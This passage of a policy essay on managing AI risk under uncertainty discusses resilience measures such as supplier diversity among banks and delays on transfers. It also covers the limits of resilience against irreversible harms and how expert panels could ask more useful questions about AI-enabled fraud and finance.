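Later events suggest that security still gets attention first. After the study's cutoff, President Trump issued an executive order on voluntary early government access to advanced models, amid concern about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?*

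A better measure of readiness in finance would also include the relevant general laws, the number of bank examiners who can assess an AI system, their budget, and how often they have ordered a bank to change such a system. Régis and Martin-Bariteau similarly argue in a policy brief that the results of governments' own use of AI depend more on institutional capacity and accountability than on how sophisticated the technology is.

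### Acting without a reliable probability

Both the ratings and the documents are easier to use if officials know roughly how likely each harm is, but they often don't. For such cases, the *Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers* proposes that governments reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread, and keep the ability to change course as they learn more. Catherine Régis also co-wrote this guide, with two other researchers and support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

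*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 4 December 2026) distinguishes risk, where people can estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, from uncertainty, where they can't reliably estimate one or both. For example, researchers may know that a model can help with certain hacking tasks without knowing how much it will increase cyberattacks across an economy. There is little history to learn from, models change quickly, and their behaviour in tests doesn't always predict their behaviour in use.

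Waiting for better evidence also carries a risk, because the evidence may arrive too late to prevent the harm. Business Standard's *Why United Nations wants stronger global oversight as AI evolves rapidly* reports that a UN scientific panel describes the same "evidence dilemma". Existing estimates also disagree, as the gap between specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament showed.

A government can limit harm without settling such a dispute. In an invented example, ten banks use AI to approve payments, and each supplier's system has a 5 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year. The chance that all ten banks fail together is 5 percent if they share a supplier, but about one in ten trillion if each uses a different one and the failures are independent. Experts may disagree about whether the 5 percent should be 1 percent or 20, but using several suppliers makes a joint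 failure much less likely in either case. A regulator can also find out who supplies each bank without asking an expert panel.

This is a good argument for cheap measures that help against many dangers. A one-day delay on large transfers to new recipients, for example, would stop some scams whether the caller was a person or a machine. The argument is less helpful when measures are expensive and compete for the same budget. A finance ministry that can pay for either backup payment systems or better hospital security still needs some idea of whether payment systems or hospital security is more likely to fail, and how much damage each failure would do. Régis and her co-authors allow for this, since they object only to relying on such predictions alone.

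Resilience also works badly against harms that are irreversible or spread faster than anyone can respond. Deaths from an engineered virus can't be reversed, unlike the loss of a bank's records in a cyberattack. For such dangers, preventing the first release matters more than limiting the damage afterwards.

It may also be unfair for governments to respond mainly by telling banks, hospitals and schools to protect themselves, because these institutions would pay for the protection while developers would have no new reason to be careful. Governments could partly address this by charging developers for some of the cost. CETaS's *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), an earlier guide for British policymakers, also called for resilience but recommended that companies help shape policy under government leadership.

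### Different questions for a panel

Under the guide's approach, a facilitator would assume an attack and ask panelists about the response: "If criminals began using cloned voices against customers of ten large banks tomorrow, how many hours would pass before the banks warned one another?" This would be more useful than asking "How likely is AI fraud to cause a catastrophe by 2030?", which requires a panelist to predict the technology, the criminals and the banks' defences at once.

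To learn how harm spreads, the facilitator might ask which services would stop within a day if the largest payment processor went offline. The facilitator could also ask what evidence would persuade a regulator to withdraw a safeguard, and how long withdrawal would take. These questions need different panelists. The head of a bank's fraud department will probably answer the first one better than an AI alignment specialist, although the specialist may know about an attack that the bank has not considered.

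The facilitator could fix the problem with the vulnerability ratings by asking for one rating that ignores existing rules and another that takes them into account. If finance scored 5 and then 2, the general laws would be providing most of the protection. If it scored 5 both times, the facilitator could ask whether the law has a gap or the regulator lacks staff.

The facilitator could also send the panel the 36 detailed documents on finance, with a lawyer's summary of the relevant general laws, before the second round, so that panelists have facts as well as one another's opinions. If half the panel received the summary and the other half saw only the group's ratings, she could find out how much of the expressed concern came from not knowing the law.
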